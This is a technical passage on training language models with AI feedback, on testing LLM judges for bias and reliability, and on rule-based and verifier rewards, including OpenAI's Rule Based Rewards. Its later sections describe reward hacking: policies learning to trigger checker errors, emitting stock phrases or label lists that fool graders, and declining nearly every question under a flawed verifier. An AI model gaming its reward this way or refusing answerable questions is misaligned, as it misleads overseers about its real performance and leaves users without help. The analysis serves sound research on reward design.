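RLAIF's lead on harmlessness was statistically significant. But this measure doesn't include helpfulness, so a model that refused every request would score 100%. We can't tell from this result which policy gave better answers to people with sensitive but legitimate questions.

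A judge the same size as the policy agreed with people on only 62.7% of the summary pairs. Surprisingly, the policy trained with this judge still beat the starting model 68% of the time, which was not significantly different from the 71% with a large judge (p = 0.07). Perhaps the reward model averaged out some of the judge's errors. The reward model matched human preferences on 66.4% of held-out pairs, although that was on a different test set from the judge's.

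Direct scoring with a judge of this size did even better. Raters preferred its summaries to those of the corresponding policy trained with a reward model 60% of the time, or 56% after correcting for length. In helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting policy were exactly the same model, and training still produced replies that people preferred 66% of the time. A judge therefore doesn't have to be better than the starting policy, because it can be enough for the model to recognise good answers more reliably than it writes them.

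Lee and colleagues also found that a reward model's accuracy was a poor predictor of how good the resulting policy would be. For helpful dialogue, the reward model trained on human labels predicted held-out human preferences 76.0% of the time, against 67.8% for the one trained on AI labels, yet the resulting policies were equally good. For summaries, AI labels from detailed instructions with reasoning produced a less accurate reward model than AI labels from the short instruction (74.2% against 77.9%) but a better policy, whose summaries people preferred 59% of the time. Developers choosing between labelling prompts should therefore train a policy with each and compare the answers, if they have the resources.

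Combining human and AI labels for summaries did not improve on human labels alone. The model trained on both beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone in the same experiment, but the difference was not significant. Lee and colleagues suggest alternatives they did not test, such as training on AI labels first and then collecting human preferences on the improved model's answers.

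"RLAIF vs. RLHF" estimates that an AI label costs $0.06 and a human label $0.67. The AI figure covers judging each pair of responses in both orders and generating the reasoning. Both figures use 2023 prices and leave out the cost of training annotators. For medicine, law and employment, the paper still considers carefully trained human experts the gold standard.

### When imitating the judge works better

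A model good enough to judge answers can often write good ones itself. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) compares the value of such a model's judgments and answers as training data. Open-source developers at the time commonly fine-tuned a model on answers from GPT-3.5, then used the stronger GPT-4 as the judge for RLAIF. The resulting gains might have come from training on comparisons or just from using a stronger model.

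To find out, Sharma and colleagues took one set of prompts from ShareGPT, a public dataset of chatbot conversations, and used it to train several base models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek, in four ways:

- fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts
- fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then DPO on pairs labelled by GPT-4 for the other 90%
- fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts
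- fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers to 10% of the prompts, then DPO on pairs labelled by GPT-4 for the other 90%

GPT-4 then compared each trained model's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older GPT-3 model.

In models fine-tuned on GPT-3.5's answers, training on feedback from GPT-4 could raise the win rate by more than 10 percentage points, though Llama 7B gained much less. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers alone worked as well or better for every base model, and adding GPT-4's feedback after that helped little or not at all. The results were similar with Claude in place of GPT-4.

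Sharma and colleagues illustrate one possible reason with a simulation in which a model chooses among 100 actions. A strong teacher's choices rank around the 80th percentile and a weak student's around the 40th. A student trained on 500,000 comparisons of its own choices still did worse than a model that imitated 500,000 of the teacher's choices, because the student rarely produced anything good enough to reinforce. This explanation fits the case where GPT-3.5 wrote the fine-tuning data, but it is less convincing where GPT-4 did, because each preference pair in that case included one of GPT-4's answers.

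The base model may matter too. Mistral 7B reached a win rate of 71.1% when its pairs contained its own answers and 68.5% when they contained Llama 7B's. Llama 7B learned poorly from the pairs, reaching 45.0% with its own answers and only 47.6% with Mistral's better ones.

The study has no human ratings. GPT-4 judged answers during training and evaluated the models afterwards with the same prompt, which should favour the models trained on its feedback. But it might also prefer answers that imitate its own style, which would favour plain fine-tuning. The results also come from DPO on a fixed set of preference pairs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that carefully tuned PPO can outperform DPO on harder preference data, especially when the policy needs to explore with its own answers. Sharma and colleagues claim only that copying the RLHF procedure with a model in place of people may be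 a poor use of the model.

They do not extend the conclusion to human feedback, because people find it easier to compare answers than to write them. A language model can need more compute to compare two answers than to write one, because it first has to read the prompt and both answers.

### What the two studies imply for current models

Lee and colleagues showed that AI labels can match human ones on short answers that a judge can assess by reading them. Judges have improved a lot since PaLM 2, so this should hold at least as well for such tasks today. But current policies also write long technical answers whose mistakes are hard to find, and neither study tested those. A stronger judge helps with these answers only if it has improved as much as the policy has.

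Recent overviews still rely on the 2023 experiments. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) cites Lee and colleagues for the claim that RLAIF can be competitive "in some settings". *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) cites the same comparison. It also cites Li and colleagues (2024), who found that RLAIF made answers more harmless but sometimes less correct, and responded by combining human and AI feedback.

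The lesson from Sharma and colleagues depends on whether developers have access to a stronger model. A team training a small model usually has access to one, and should try fine-tuning on its answers before building a feedback pipeline. A company training the most capable model has no stronger model to imitate. The experiment in which a model successfully judged its own answers is more relevant to that company, although the experiment used a small model and a single round of training.

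### How Anthropic combines the two

Anthropic still uses human feedback alongside Constitutional AI, the method it introduced in 2022. In 2023, Anthropic said that the constitution guided Claude during training both in revising its own answers and in choosing the more harmless answer, and that the model received no human data on harmlessness. In 2025, Anthropic listed human feedback, Constitutional AI and the training of selected character traits as training methods for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.

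In January 2026, Anthropic replaced the constitution's list of separate principles with a long document that explains the reasons behind them. Anthropic argues that models need to understand these reasons to handle unfamiliar situations, although it keeps some absolute prohibitions for high-stakes risks such as bioweapons. Claude uses the document to write training conversations and suitable responses, and to rank possible responses. Later models can be trained on all of this data. The constitution now covers far more than harmlessness, including helpfulness and honesty.

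People still compare answers too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 states that post-training aimed at the values in the constitution, and that Anthropic engages crowd workers for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. These descriptions don't give the proportions of human and AI labels or explain which requests get which. Anthropic also says that the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include users' feedback and bug reports, but that description doesn't specify whether any of it serves as a reward.

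## Testing whether a model judge is reliable enough for a task

The largest PaLM 2 judge agreed with human annotators on 78% of summary pairs, but that doesn't tell a developer how well a current judge will assess tax advice in Spanish. Developers have to test the judge on their own task. A reasonable procedure has six steps:

1. Draw a random sample of prompts from the real task, with answers from the current policy.
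2. Have several qualified people label every item without seeing the judge's verdicts or each other's.
3. Measure how far these people agree with each other.
4. Compare the judge with them on the same items.
5. Change things that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the answers, and see whether the verdicts change.
6. Repeat the test when the judge, its prompt or the policy changes.

### The sample and the annotators

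The test sample should contain choices as hard as those the judge will face in training. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score answers from capable models, and the scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference labels. Adding a deliberately bad answer for each prompt raised the correlation to 0.82, although the judge was no better at telling the good answers apart.

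Results should also be broken down by language and by the criterion being judged. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve judges on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored almost the same on overall quality (48.1 and 49.1 out of 100), but on truthfulness GPT-4o-mini scored 28.8 and Gemini 53.2.

A judge's measured agreement with humans can depend on which humans rated the data. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores with ratings from two groups of people on the same 1,600 news summaries. The scores had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with the average of three experts, depending on which quality was rated, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the average of five crowd workers. Each crowd worker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the others, so they weren't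 rating at random. But their ratings depended mainly on which article a summary came from, and hardly at all on which system wrote it. The experts' ratings predicted the crowd workers' ratings no better than the judge's scores did.

Narayanan doesn't claim that the experts were right. They also followed a different procedure, rating in two rounds and seeing each other's first scores before the second. But ratings that barely distinguish between systems are of little use to developers who want to know which summary is better, however consistent those ratings are.

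### What 80% agreement means

Suppose a judge and the human annotators choose the same answer in 80% of 200 pairs. The 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{200}} \approx 0.055$$

or about 5.5 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 74.5% to 85.5%. Halving the margin would take 800 pairs.

Some of this agreement would occur by chance. If the judge and the annotators each choose the first answer half of the time, they would agree on 50% of pairs even if their choices were unrelated. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the judge covers:

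$$\kappa = \frac{0.8-0.5}{1-0.5} = 0.6$$

Chance agreement is higher when one label dominates. In PRIMEAPE, annotators called 94.6% of pairs a tie on safety. A judge that answered "tie" every time would agree with them on 94.6% of pairs and have a kappa of 0.

Whether 80% agreement between the judge and annotators is good enough depends on how often annotators agree with each other. If two annotators agree on only 75% of pairs, the judge is about as good as one of them and could replace one with little loss. If they agree on 95%, the judge disagrees with people four times as often as they disagree with each other. It is making mistakes that people don't make, so the developers should improve it or keep the annotators.

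Kappa varies between real tasks, for both humans and model judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports a human kappa of 0.920 on one dataset, where the best judge reached 0.753. On another, the human kappa was 0.562 and the best judge reached 0.620.

A judge can look more reliable than people because the comparison is unfair. Developers often compare the judge with the majority vote or average of several people, but compare the people with each other one at a time. Suppose three annotators and a judge each choose the better of two answers 85% of the time, with independent errors. Any two annotators agree on about 75% of pairs, but the annotators' majority vote is right on 94%, and the judge agrees with that vote on 81%. The judge therefore looks better than the annotators, although it is equally accurate. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026)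 gives this as the likely reason why its judge agreed with people more than they agreed with each other.

The fair method is to leave out one annotator at a time and compare both that person and the model judge with the remaining annotators. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) describes a formal version, the Alternative Annotator Test, which checks whether the model matches the remaining annotators at least as well as the left-out annotator does.

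### Order, length and self-preference

Developers can detect order bias by showing the judge each pair in both orders, as Lee and colleagues did, and counting how often it picks the same position twice. A judge that chose at random would pick the same position twice for about half of the pairs.

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four model judges compare 1,200 pairs of summaries of similar length. The judges picked the same position before and after the two summaries were swapped in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. They mostly favoured the summary next to the article, so moving the article usually reversed the bias. Letting the judge answer "equal" and having it reflect before choosing reduced inconsistent verdicts by 44% to 65%. The problem can be worse with long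 answers. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4o-mini picked the same position both times in 78.7% of pairs in one dataset.

Averaging a judge's verdicts across both orders of the two responses turns inconsistent pairs into ties, so a judge that is inconsistent on half the pairs provides information about only the other half.

Length bias is harder to establish, because longer answers are sometimes better. In the summary study, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner. When Zarei and colleagues held every summary to a word budget, which cut the typical difference in length from 13 or 14 words to about one, the longer summary won 57%. So many of the verdicts had depended on length, or on the extra content that came with it. The study had no human labels to show whether those verdicts were wrong.

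There are two better ways to detect length bias. One is to check whether the judge prefers the longer answer more often than people do on the same pairs, as ten of the twelve judges in PRIMEAPE did. The other is to pad answers with harmless filler, as Yang and colleagues did. Their measure of bias was 0.547 for the smallest judge and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models, which were among the stronger judges.

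Similar edits can test for other weaknesses. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) paraphrased answers and changed their blank lines, spacing and indentation, none of which should affect the score. They also rewrote answers to reverse the correct verdict and checked whether the judges noticed. On two of the three benchmarks that included these edits, the judges did worst on the formatting changes. No judge was reliable on every benchmark, although each test used only 10 or 16 items.

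Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers, or those of related models, more highly than they deserve. A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, so a high win rate for them is weak evidence of self-preference. Mikhailov and colleagues compared judges with human annotators and with unrelated judges on the same answers, and found self-preference in nine of twelve pairings of a judge with a related model. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a stricter test, which takes questions the judge answered wrongly and measures whether it favours its own wrong answer more than a wrong answer from an equally capable model.

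Hiding who wrote each answer helps, but may not be enough. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that judges' preference for their own output disappeared when they didn't know its source. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, even when the label was false. However, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found the same preference even when judges graded against written criteria, and found it was stronger for outputs the judge recognised as its own.

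In reinforcement learning, all the answers to a prompt usually come from the policy, so the judge can't favour one model over another. It could still favour the answers most like its own writing, which would gradually shift the policy towards the judge's style.

### Consistent judges can still be wrong

These bias tests are cheap because most need no human labels, but a judge can pass them and still choose badly. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) gave judges two copies of the same answer to see whether they would prefer one. Qwen2.5-32B never did in 102 tasks, with either neutral or strict instructions. When one answer was better, it chose that answer 82% of the time with the neutral instructions but only 59% with the strict ones, counting ties as misses.

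A convincing explanation isn't evidence that a judge's verdict is correct either. Mikhailov and colleagues found that judges could write supporting explanations even for verdicts that people disagreed with.

Agreement between different model judges is also weak evidence of reliability. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 analyse European Court of Human Rights cases on freedom of expression, using three different prompts. Three senior law students compared its reasoning in 22 cases with the court's own and scored how comprehensive each step was, mostly from 1 to 5. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 did the same.

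The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works with more than two raters and with ordered scores. Alpha was 0.41 among the judges and 0.09 among the students. But the judges' scores correlated weakly with the students' average, at 0.16 to 0.33. The judges seem to have shared a standard that differed from the students'.

The students' alpha was low even though their scores were within one point of each other 87% of the time. They gave mostly high scores, and when nearly all scores are 4 or 5, raters would often agree by chance. Alpha discounts chance agreement, so it can be low even when raters' scores are close. Raina and colleagues therefore call the low value an artefact.

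The same narrow range makes it hard for any judge to match the students' average. If single ratings have a reliability of $R_1$, the average of three has a reliability of

$$R_3 = \frac{3R_1}{1+2R_1}$$

With $R_1 = 0.09$, $R_3$ is about 0.23, and even a perfect judge would have an expected correlation with the average of only $\sqrt{0.23} \approx 0.48$. This rough calculation suggests that the judges' correlations of 0.16 to 0.33 were poor but not hopeless. The judges and the students also ranked the three prompts in the same order. The judges could be useful for choosing a prompt by its average results, but much less useful for rewarding individual answers.

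A study of criminal sentencing in China, *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), had better results. Its policy lists the factors that should affect a sentence, such as the amount stolen or a confession, before it predicts the sentence. Three legal experts and several model judges rated these lists from 1 to 10 in 200 cases.

| Rater | Correlation |
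|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 0.637 |
| Qwen3-32B with the experts' combined score | 0.587 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with the experts' combined score | 0.451 |
| GPT-4o with the experts' combined score | 0.324 |

Qwen3-32B looks almost as good as an expert only because this is the same unfair comparison as before. By the formula above, a fourth expert would have a correlation of about 0.73 with the average of the other three. Still, Qwen3-32B did much better than any judge in the human rights study.

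One likely reason is that the question was narrower. The judge had to decide whether the listed factors fitted the facts of the case, whereas the judge in the human rights study had to assess how completely a model had reasoned compared with a court. The scoring instructions were also very specific. For example, the judge had to take off three to five points if the facts contradicted a key factor. A small 8-billion-parameter model wrote the lists, so their quality probably varied more than that of GPT-5.4's analyses, and wider variation makes high correlations easier to achieve. The studies differ in too many ways to say which of these mattered most.

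The choice of judge also mattered. GPT-4o did about as badly as the best judge in the human rights study. Chen and colleagues suggest this may be because it had seen less Chinese legal text. Developers who had tested only GPT-4o might have concluded that models couldn't do the task.

Chen and colleagues also used Qwen3-32B's scores as 20% of the reward in training. The other 80% depended on whether the predicted sentence fell in the right range. After 140 training steps, the policy predicted the right range in 38.4% of cases in one test set, compared with 36.2% when trained without the judge. So an imperfect judge can help, at least as a small part of a reward based mostly on an automatic check.

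### Choosing among answers to one prompt

In training, the judge's most important job is to tell better answers from worse ones to the same prompt. A high correlation between its scores and true quality across many prompts doesn't show that it can. Suppose one prompt has two good answers, with true qualities of 0.9 and 0.8, and another has two poor ones, with 0.3 and 0.2. A judge gives both good answers a 9 and both poor ones a 3. The correlation is 0.99, but the judge's scores don't show which answer to either prompt is better.

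These tied scores would give GRPO no training signal. Small scoring errors can also have a large effect, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. An 8 among three 7s gets the same adjusted reward, about 1.73, as a 10 among three 2s. If the judge gave that 8 because of a neat layout, the policy would learn to produce neat layouts.

Landesberg measured the problem on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with four answers to each. GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100. The correlation was 0.47 overall but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. The judge picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% by chance. Choosing the highest-scoring answer gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would have given.

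The main reason was that both the judge's scores and the reference labels varied much more between prompts than between answers to the same prompt. The judge also used only about 20 different scores, so two answers to the same prompt tied 67% of the time.

Asking the judge to compare two answers directly can help. On 7,000 pairs, it reduced ties from 60% to 4% and raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%. But in two smaller tests, comparing all four answers with each other did worse than scoring them separately. The share fell from 26% to 12% with GPT-4.1-mini, and from 80% to 69% with GPT-5, which was tested on only 40 prompts. Developers should therefore test the exact method they intend to use, with the same number of answers per prompt.

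Better judges helped more reliably. In a comparison of five, GPT-5.2 had a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and achieved 69% of the possible improvement, while Llama 3.3 70B had a correlation of 0.23 and achieved 19%. Landesberg suggests that a judge becomes useful for picking the best of four responses at a within-prompt correlation of around 0.4. This threshold comes from one dataset, whose stored reference scores are imperfect measures of quality, and the study didn't train a policy. A weak but unbiased judge might still be useful over many training steps, since random errors partly cancel out.

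### New judges and new policies

Replacing a judge with a newer or larger one doesn't guarantee better verdicts. Yang and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax M2 on four datasets. Moving from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters clearly improved Qwen3's accuracy on two of the datasets. No other move to the next size or release produced a statistically reliable gain. On one dataset, the largest Qwen3 was slightly less accurate than the smallest (76.9% versus 77.9%).

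More accurate judges tended to have less order bias, but even MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts on one dataset when the answers swapped places. Developers who use a judge through a company's API should record its exact version and rerun the test after any update.

Extra votes can't replace a better judge, because the votes tend to share the same errors. Taking the majority of five votes from the smallest Qwen3 model raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Mixing models may not help much either. In PRIMEAPE, a majority vote of the top five judges scored slightly below the best judge alone.

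Judges can also become outdated as the models they assess improve. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to pick the correct one of two solutions to difficult mathematics problems. They used three base models and three training methods. When the training solutions came from older, weaker models, all nine judges were 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points less accurate on solutions from newer, stronger models.

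Some of that drop may reflect harder comparisons, since a strong model's mistakes can be subtler. Retraining gives a better measure of ageing. Judges trained on the stronger models' solutions were 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurate on them than the outdated judges, and about as accurate on the older models' solutions. In nearly every case, judges were also less accurate on questions that hadn't appeared in their training, by as much as 10.2 points.

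These experiments covered fine-tuned judges and questions with known answers, so the reliability of a general model that has only been given a prompt may change differently over time. But the policy changes throughout reinforcement learning, so testing a judge on the policy's early answers gives little evidence of how well it will judge later ones. During a long run, developers should draw a fresh sample of the policy's answers and have people label it. Using the judge's own labels as well can reduce the number of human labels needed, but only to a limited extent.

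### Signs that a judge should not be used as a reward

No study offers a pass mark that works for every task, and the right standard also depends on how hard the policy will optimise against the judge. Rubrics need their own test, because deciding whether an answer meets one criterion may take a weaker judge than an overall comparison. The following results are nevertheless good reasons not to train on a judge's verdicts:

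- **The judge is clearly worse than a held-out annotator.** The gap should be larger than the margin of error, and the test should use the current policy's answers.
- **People can't agree on what the judge should reward.** If qualified annotators hardly agree, there is no reliable standard to test the judge against. A narrower question may solve this, as it may have done in the sentencing study.
- **It barely beats chance among answers to the same prompt.** Frequent ties waste computing power, and confident wrong choices teach the policy the wrong thing.
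- **Padding or formatting raises the score.** The policy can produce both at will, so this is more dangerous in training than in a one-off evaluation. Order bias is less serious if the judge sees every pair both ways round.
- **It misses errors that someone has planted.** If changing a correct dose to a dangerous one doesn't lower the score, the policy has no reason to get the dose right.
- **The reward rises but people see no improvement.** Developers should then stop the run, even if the judge passed every test beforehand.

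## Turning written rules and automatic checks into rewards

Automatic checks and graded rules both turn written requirements into rewards. Checks are simpler because a program can apply them without a model's judgment.

### What a program can check

For a question with a known answer, the program finds the final answer in the response, often in a marked box, converts it to a standard form and compares it with the known answer. For code, the program runs unit tests, which call a function in the response with chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. For a format constraint, the program might try to read the response as JSON, a structured format that software can process.

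These checks differ widely in how much of a request they cover. A function that passes thorough tests does most of what the user wanted, but a summary within its word limit can still be bad, so developers have to pair a length check with some reward for quality. Even checking against a known answer is incomplete, because a policy can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning or a lucky guess.

### Why checks are harder to game than a learned score

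A policy can exploit a reward model by writing answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. If the correct answer is 42, a program that checks the final answer rewards only responses that end in 42, or in something it incorrectly matches to 42, so length, flattery and a confident tone don't increase the reward.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular programs for checking mathematics on responses from a strong reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers that passed were correct according to labels from GPT-4o, which agreed closely with human ones. Rule-based rewards also save developers the work of training a reward model, although Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, points out that these rewards are usually tied to one task.

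A policy can hack these rewards, although the literature sometimes treats this as impossible. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors and finds many examples of such hacking. Its main conclusion is that the number of errors matters less than whether the policy can learn to trigger them.

### Correct answers that fail the check

The checking programs that Huang and colleagues tested rejected 14% of correct answers on average. For example, a program may mark "180 minutes" wrong when the reference answer is "3 hours". The rejection rate reached 22% on a harder set of problems and more than 40% on general science questions. It was also higher for stronger models, which solve problems whose answers take more complicated forms.

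A checker's settings also affect which answers it accepts. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, even though every answer was mathematically identical to the reference.

A little algebra shows what random errors do to training. Let $\rho^-$ be the share of correct answers that the checker rejects and $\rho^+$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Correct answers then earn $1-\rho^-$ on average and wrong ones earn $\rho^+$, so the gap between them is

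$$J = 1 - \rho^- - \rho^+$$

If a checker rejects 14% of correct answers and accepts 1% of wrong ones, $J$, the share of correct answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts, is 0.85. The reward still favours correct answers, but the signal is 15% weaker than with a perfect checker. At $J = 0$ the policy learns nothing from the reward, and below 0 the reward favours wrong answers.

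Some models learn well even when many of their rewards are randomly wrong. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark when the rewards for 40% of the training questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% when none were. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

Huang and colleagues reduced wrong rejections by adding a small language model to recheck only the answers that the program rejects. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 55.0% to 57.3%, and training took about a quarter longer.

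But when they replaced the second model with a version fine-tuned for checking answers, the policy learned to produce outputs that it wrongly accepted, and accuracy peaked at 55.6%. The fine-tuned model had been more accurate than the original on a fixed set of answers. A verifier's accuracy on such a set is therefore a poor guide to how well it will hold up when a policy is trained against it.

### Wrong answers that pass

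A unit test covers only the inputs its author chose. Gupta and Joshi sampled programs for MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems, and report that 15.3% of those that failed a larger set of tests passed the original tests. On inspection, only about half of that 15.3% were wrong. Tests for larger tasks have the same weakness. An attacker that kept revising its attempts found a wrong fix that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix real software.

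Adding tests can cause the opposite error. When language models wrote extra tests to close these gaps, 61.9% of their repairs to the tests rejected the correct fix.

Narrow tests don't always damage the policy. The loose MBPP tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points but left accuracy on other problems almost unchanged, presumably because the policy didn't learn a general way to write wrong programs that pass.

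In one of Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, also covered by Gupta and Joshi, the checker wrongly accepted responses that contained the word "python". The policy's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. The formula for $J$ can't be used to predict this failure at the start of training, because $\rho^+$ looks tiny while the policy rarely writes "python" and rises only as the policy learns to exploit the word.

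A check can also work as written and still reward the wrong thing. Helff and colleagues used logic puzzles in which the model had to infer a general rule from labelled examples. The checker tested only whether the model's rule gave the right labels. Trained models learned to list the labels one by one instead of stating a rule, and one model did this on up to 74% of the hard puzzles.

Developers can find many of these faults before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends fuzzing, which means giving the checker many odd or malformed answers and seeing which it accepts. In small controlled settings, realistic bugs in checkers for mathematics, JSON and code let an optimiser earn high rewards with mostly incorrect answers. The paper also suggests running a permissive and a strict version of the same checker and reading the cases where they differ.

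During training, developers need a measure of accuracy that is separate from the reward. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

### A checker that taught a model to say "I don't know"

Wrongly rejecting correct answers usually slows learning, but it can do much more harm when the policy can avoid penalties by giving a safe response, such as declining to answer. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer factual questions and to admit when they didn't know. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer.

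The three-way reward gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. If a policy has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected reward for answering is $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$, so it should answer only if $p$ is above one half. If "I don't know" also earned −1, a guess could only help, because it is occasionally right.

Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions from CRAG, a benchmark that supplies web pages with each question. A language model compared each answer with the reference answer. They also trained with a simple rule-based verifier instead of the language model. Their truthfulness score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the share of correct answers in the table below can be calculated from the other figures.

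| Training | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 5.3 |
| Two-way reward, model verifier | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 20.8 |
| Three-way reward, model verifier | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |
| Three-way reward, rule-based verifier | 0.0% | 3.6% | 96.4% | −3.6 |

With the rule-based verifier, the model declined nearly every question. Wei and colleagues explain that the model verifier gives finer, more context-sensitive signals. A more specific reason may be that the rule-based verifier rejects too many correct answers. If it rejects a share $f$ of them, the expected reward for an answer that is correct with probability $p$ falls to $2p(1-f) - 1$. Once $f$ reaches one half, this is never above 0, the reward for declining, so even a policy that is certain of the answer can do no better than decline.

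CRAG's reference answers make such a rejection rate plausible. One question is how many times Lizzo has won the Grammy for Album of the Year. The reference answer is a full sentence saying that she has never won it but has two nominations, and the model answered 0. The model verifier accepted this answer, but a program comparing the two strings would have rejected it.

The good result with the model verifier doesn't seem to depend on one lenient judge, since two other language models gave the trained policy similar truthfulness scores, 35.6 and 39.7. But policies can exploit model verifiers. In a case Gupta and Joshi take from Zhao and colleagues, the judge accepted responses consisting of a stock opening, and 94% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:".

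### OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards

No program can decide whether a refusal is judgmental, so developers who want to reward a particular style of refusal need graded rules. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI built a reward from such rules. OpenAI wanted a model that refused harmful requests in a specified way without becoming over-cautious, and wanted to be able to change the specification without collecting new human labels.

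The method starts from two written policies. The content policy sorts requests into categories within four areas: erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. The behaviour policy assigns each category one of three types of response:

- **Hard refusal:** a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help, for instance when someone asks for advice on committing a crime.
- **Soft refusal:** a more caring reply that acknowledges the user's emotional state but still declines, for instance when someone asks for methods of self-harm.
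- **Compliance:** a full answer. This applies to ordinary requests and to harmless ones that resemble harmful ones, such as classifying a hateful text.

Mu and colleagues broke the desired behaviour into yes-or-no statements, which they call propositions, such as "the response contains a short apology", "the response refuses" and "the response contains judgmental language". They found that language models judge narrow statements like these more accurately than they apply a long policy all at once.

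Combinations of propositions define five ranked classes of response. From best to worst, these are the ideal response, an acceptable response with flaws of style, an unacceptable but harmless response, a response that makes no sense in the conversation, and a response with disallowed content. For a hard refusal, the ideal response must apologize and refuse without judgmental language.

A language model grader reads the conversation and one proposition, then answers "yes" or "no". The method uses the probability of "yes" rather than the answer itself. It calculates the probability of each class by multiplying the probabilities of the relevant propositions, then rescaling the results so that the five classes add up to 1. If an answer apologises with probability 0.9, refuses with probability 0.95 and is judgmental with probability 0.1, the product for the ideal class is 0.9 × 0.95 × (1 − 0.1),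 or about 0.77 before rescaling.

### Adding the rules to a reward model

The total reward is the score of an ordinary reward model, trained on human preferences about helpfulness alone, plus a weighted sum of the grader's probabilities:

$$R_{\text{tot}}(x,y) = R_{\text{rm}}(x,y) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

Here $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Each $\phi_i$ is the probability of one proposition or class, and $w_i$ is its weight. The number of these terms ranged from 18 to 23, depending on the type of response.

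Suppose a user asks how to steal a car, which calls for a hard refusal. To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses only three classes of response, with weights of 2 for an ideal refusal, 0.5 for a flawed refusal and −2 for disallowed content.

| Answer | Reward model | P(ideal) | P(flawed) | P(disallowed) | Rule term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives instructions | 2.0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −1.75 | 0.25 |
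| Refuses and scolds | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.65 | 1.25 |
| Refuses politely | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.85 | 2.35 |

The reward model ranks the instructions first because it learned only to score helpfulness. Adding the rule term reverses the whole ranking. But if the reward model had given the instructions 5 instead of 2, they would still rank first, with a total of 3.25. The weights therefore have to be set for each reward model.

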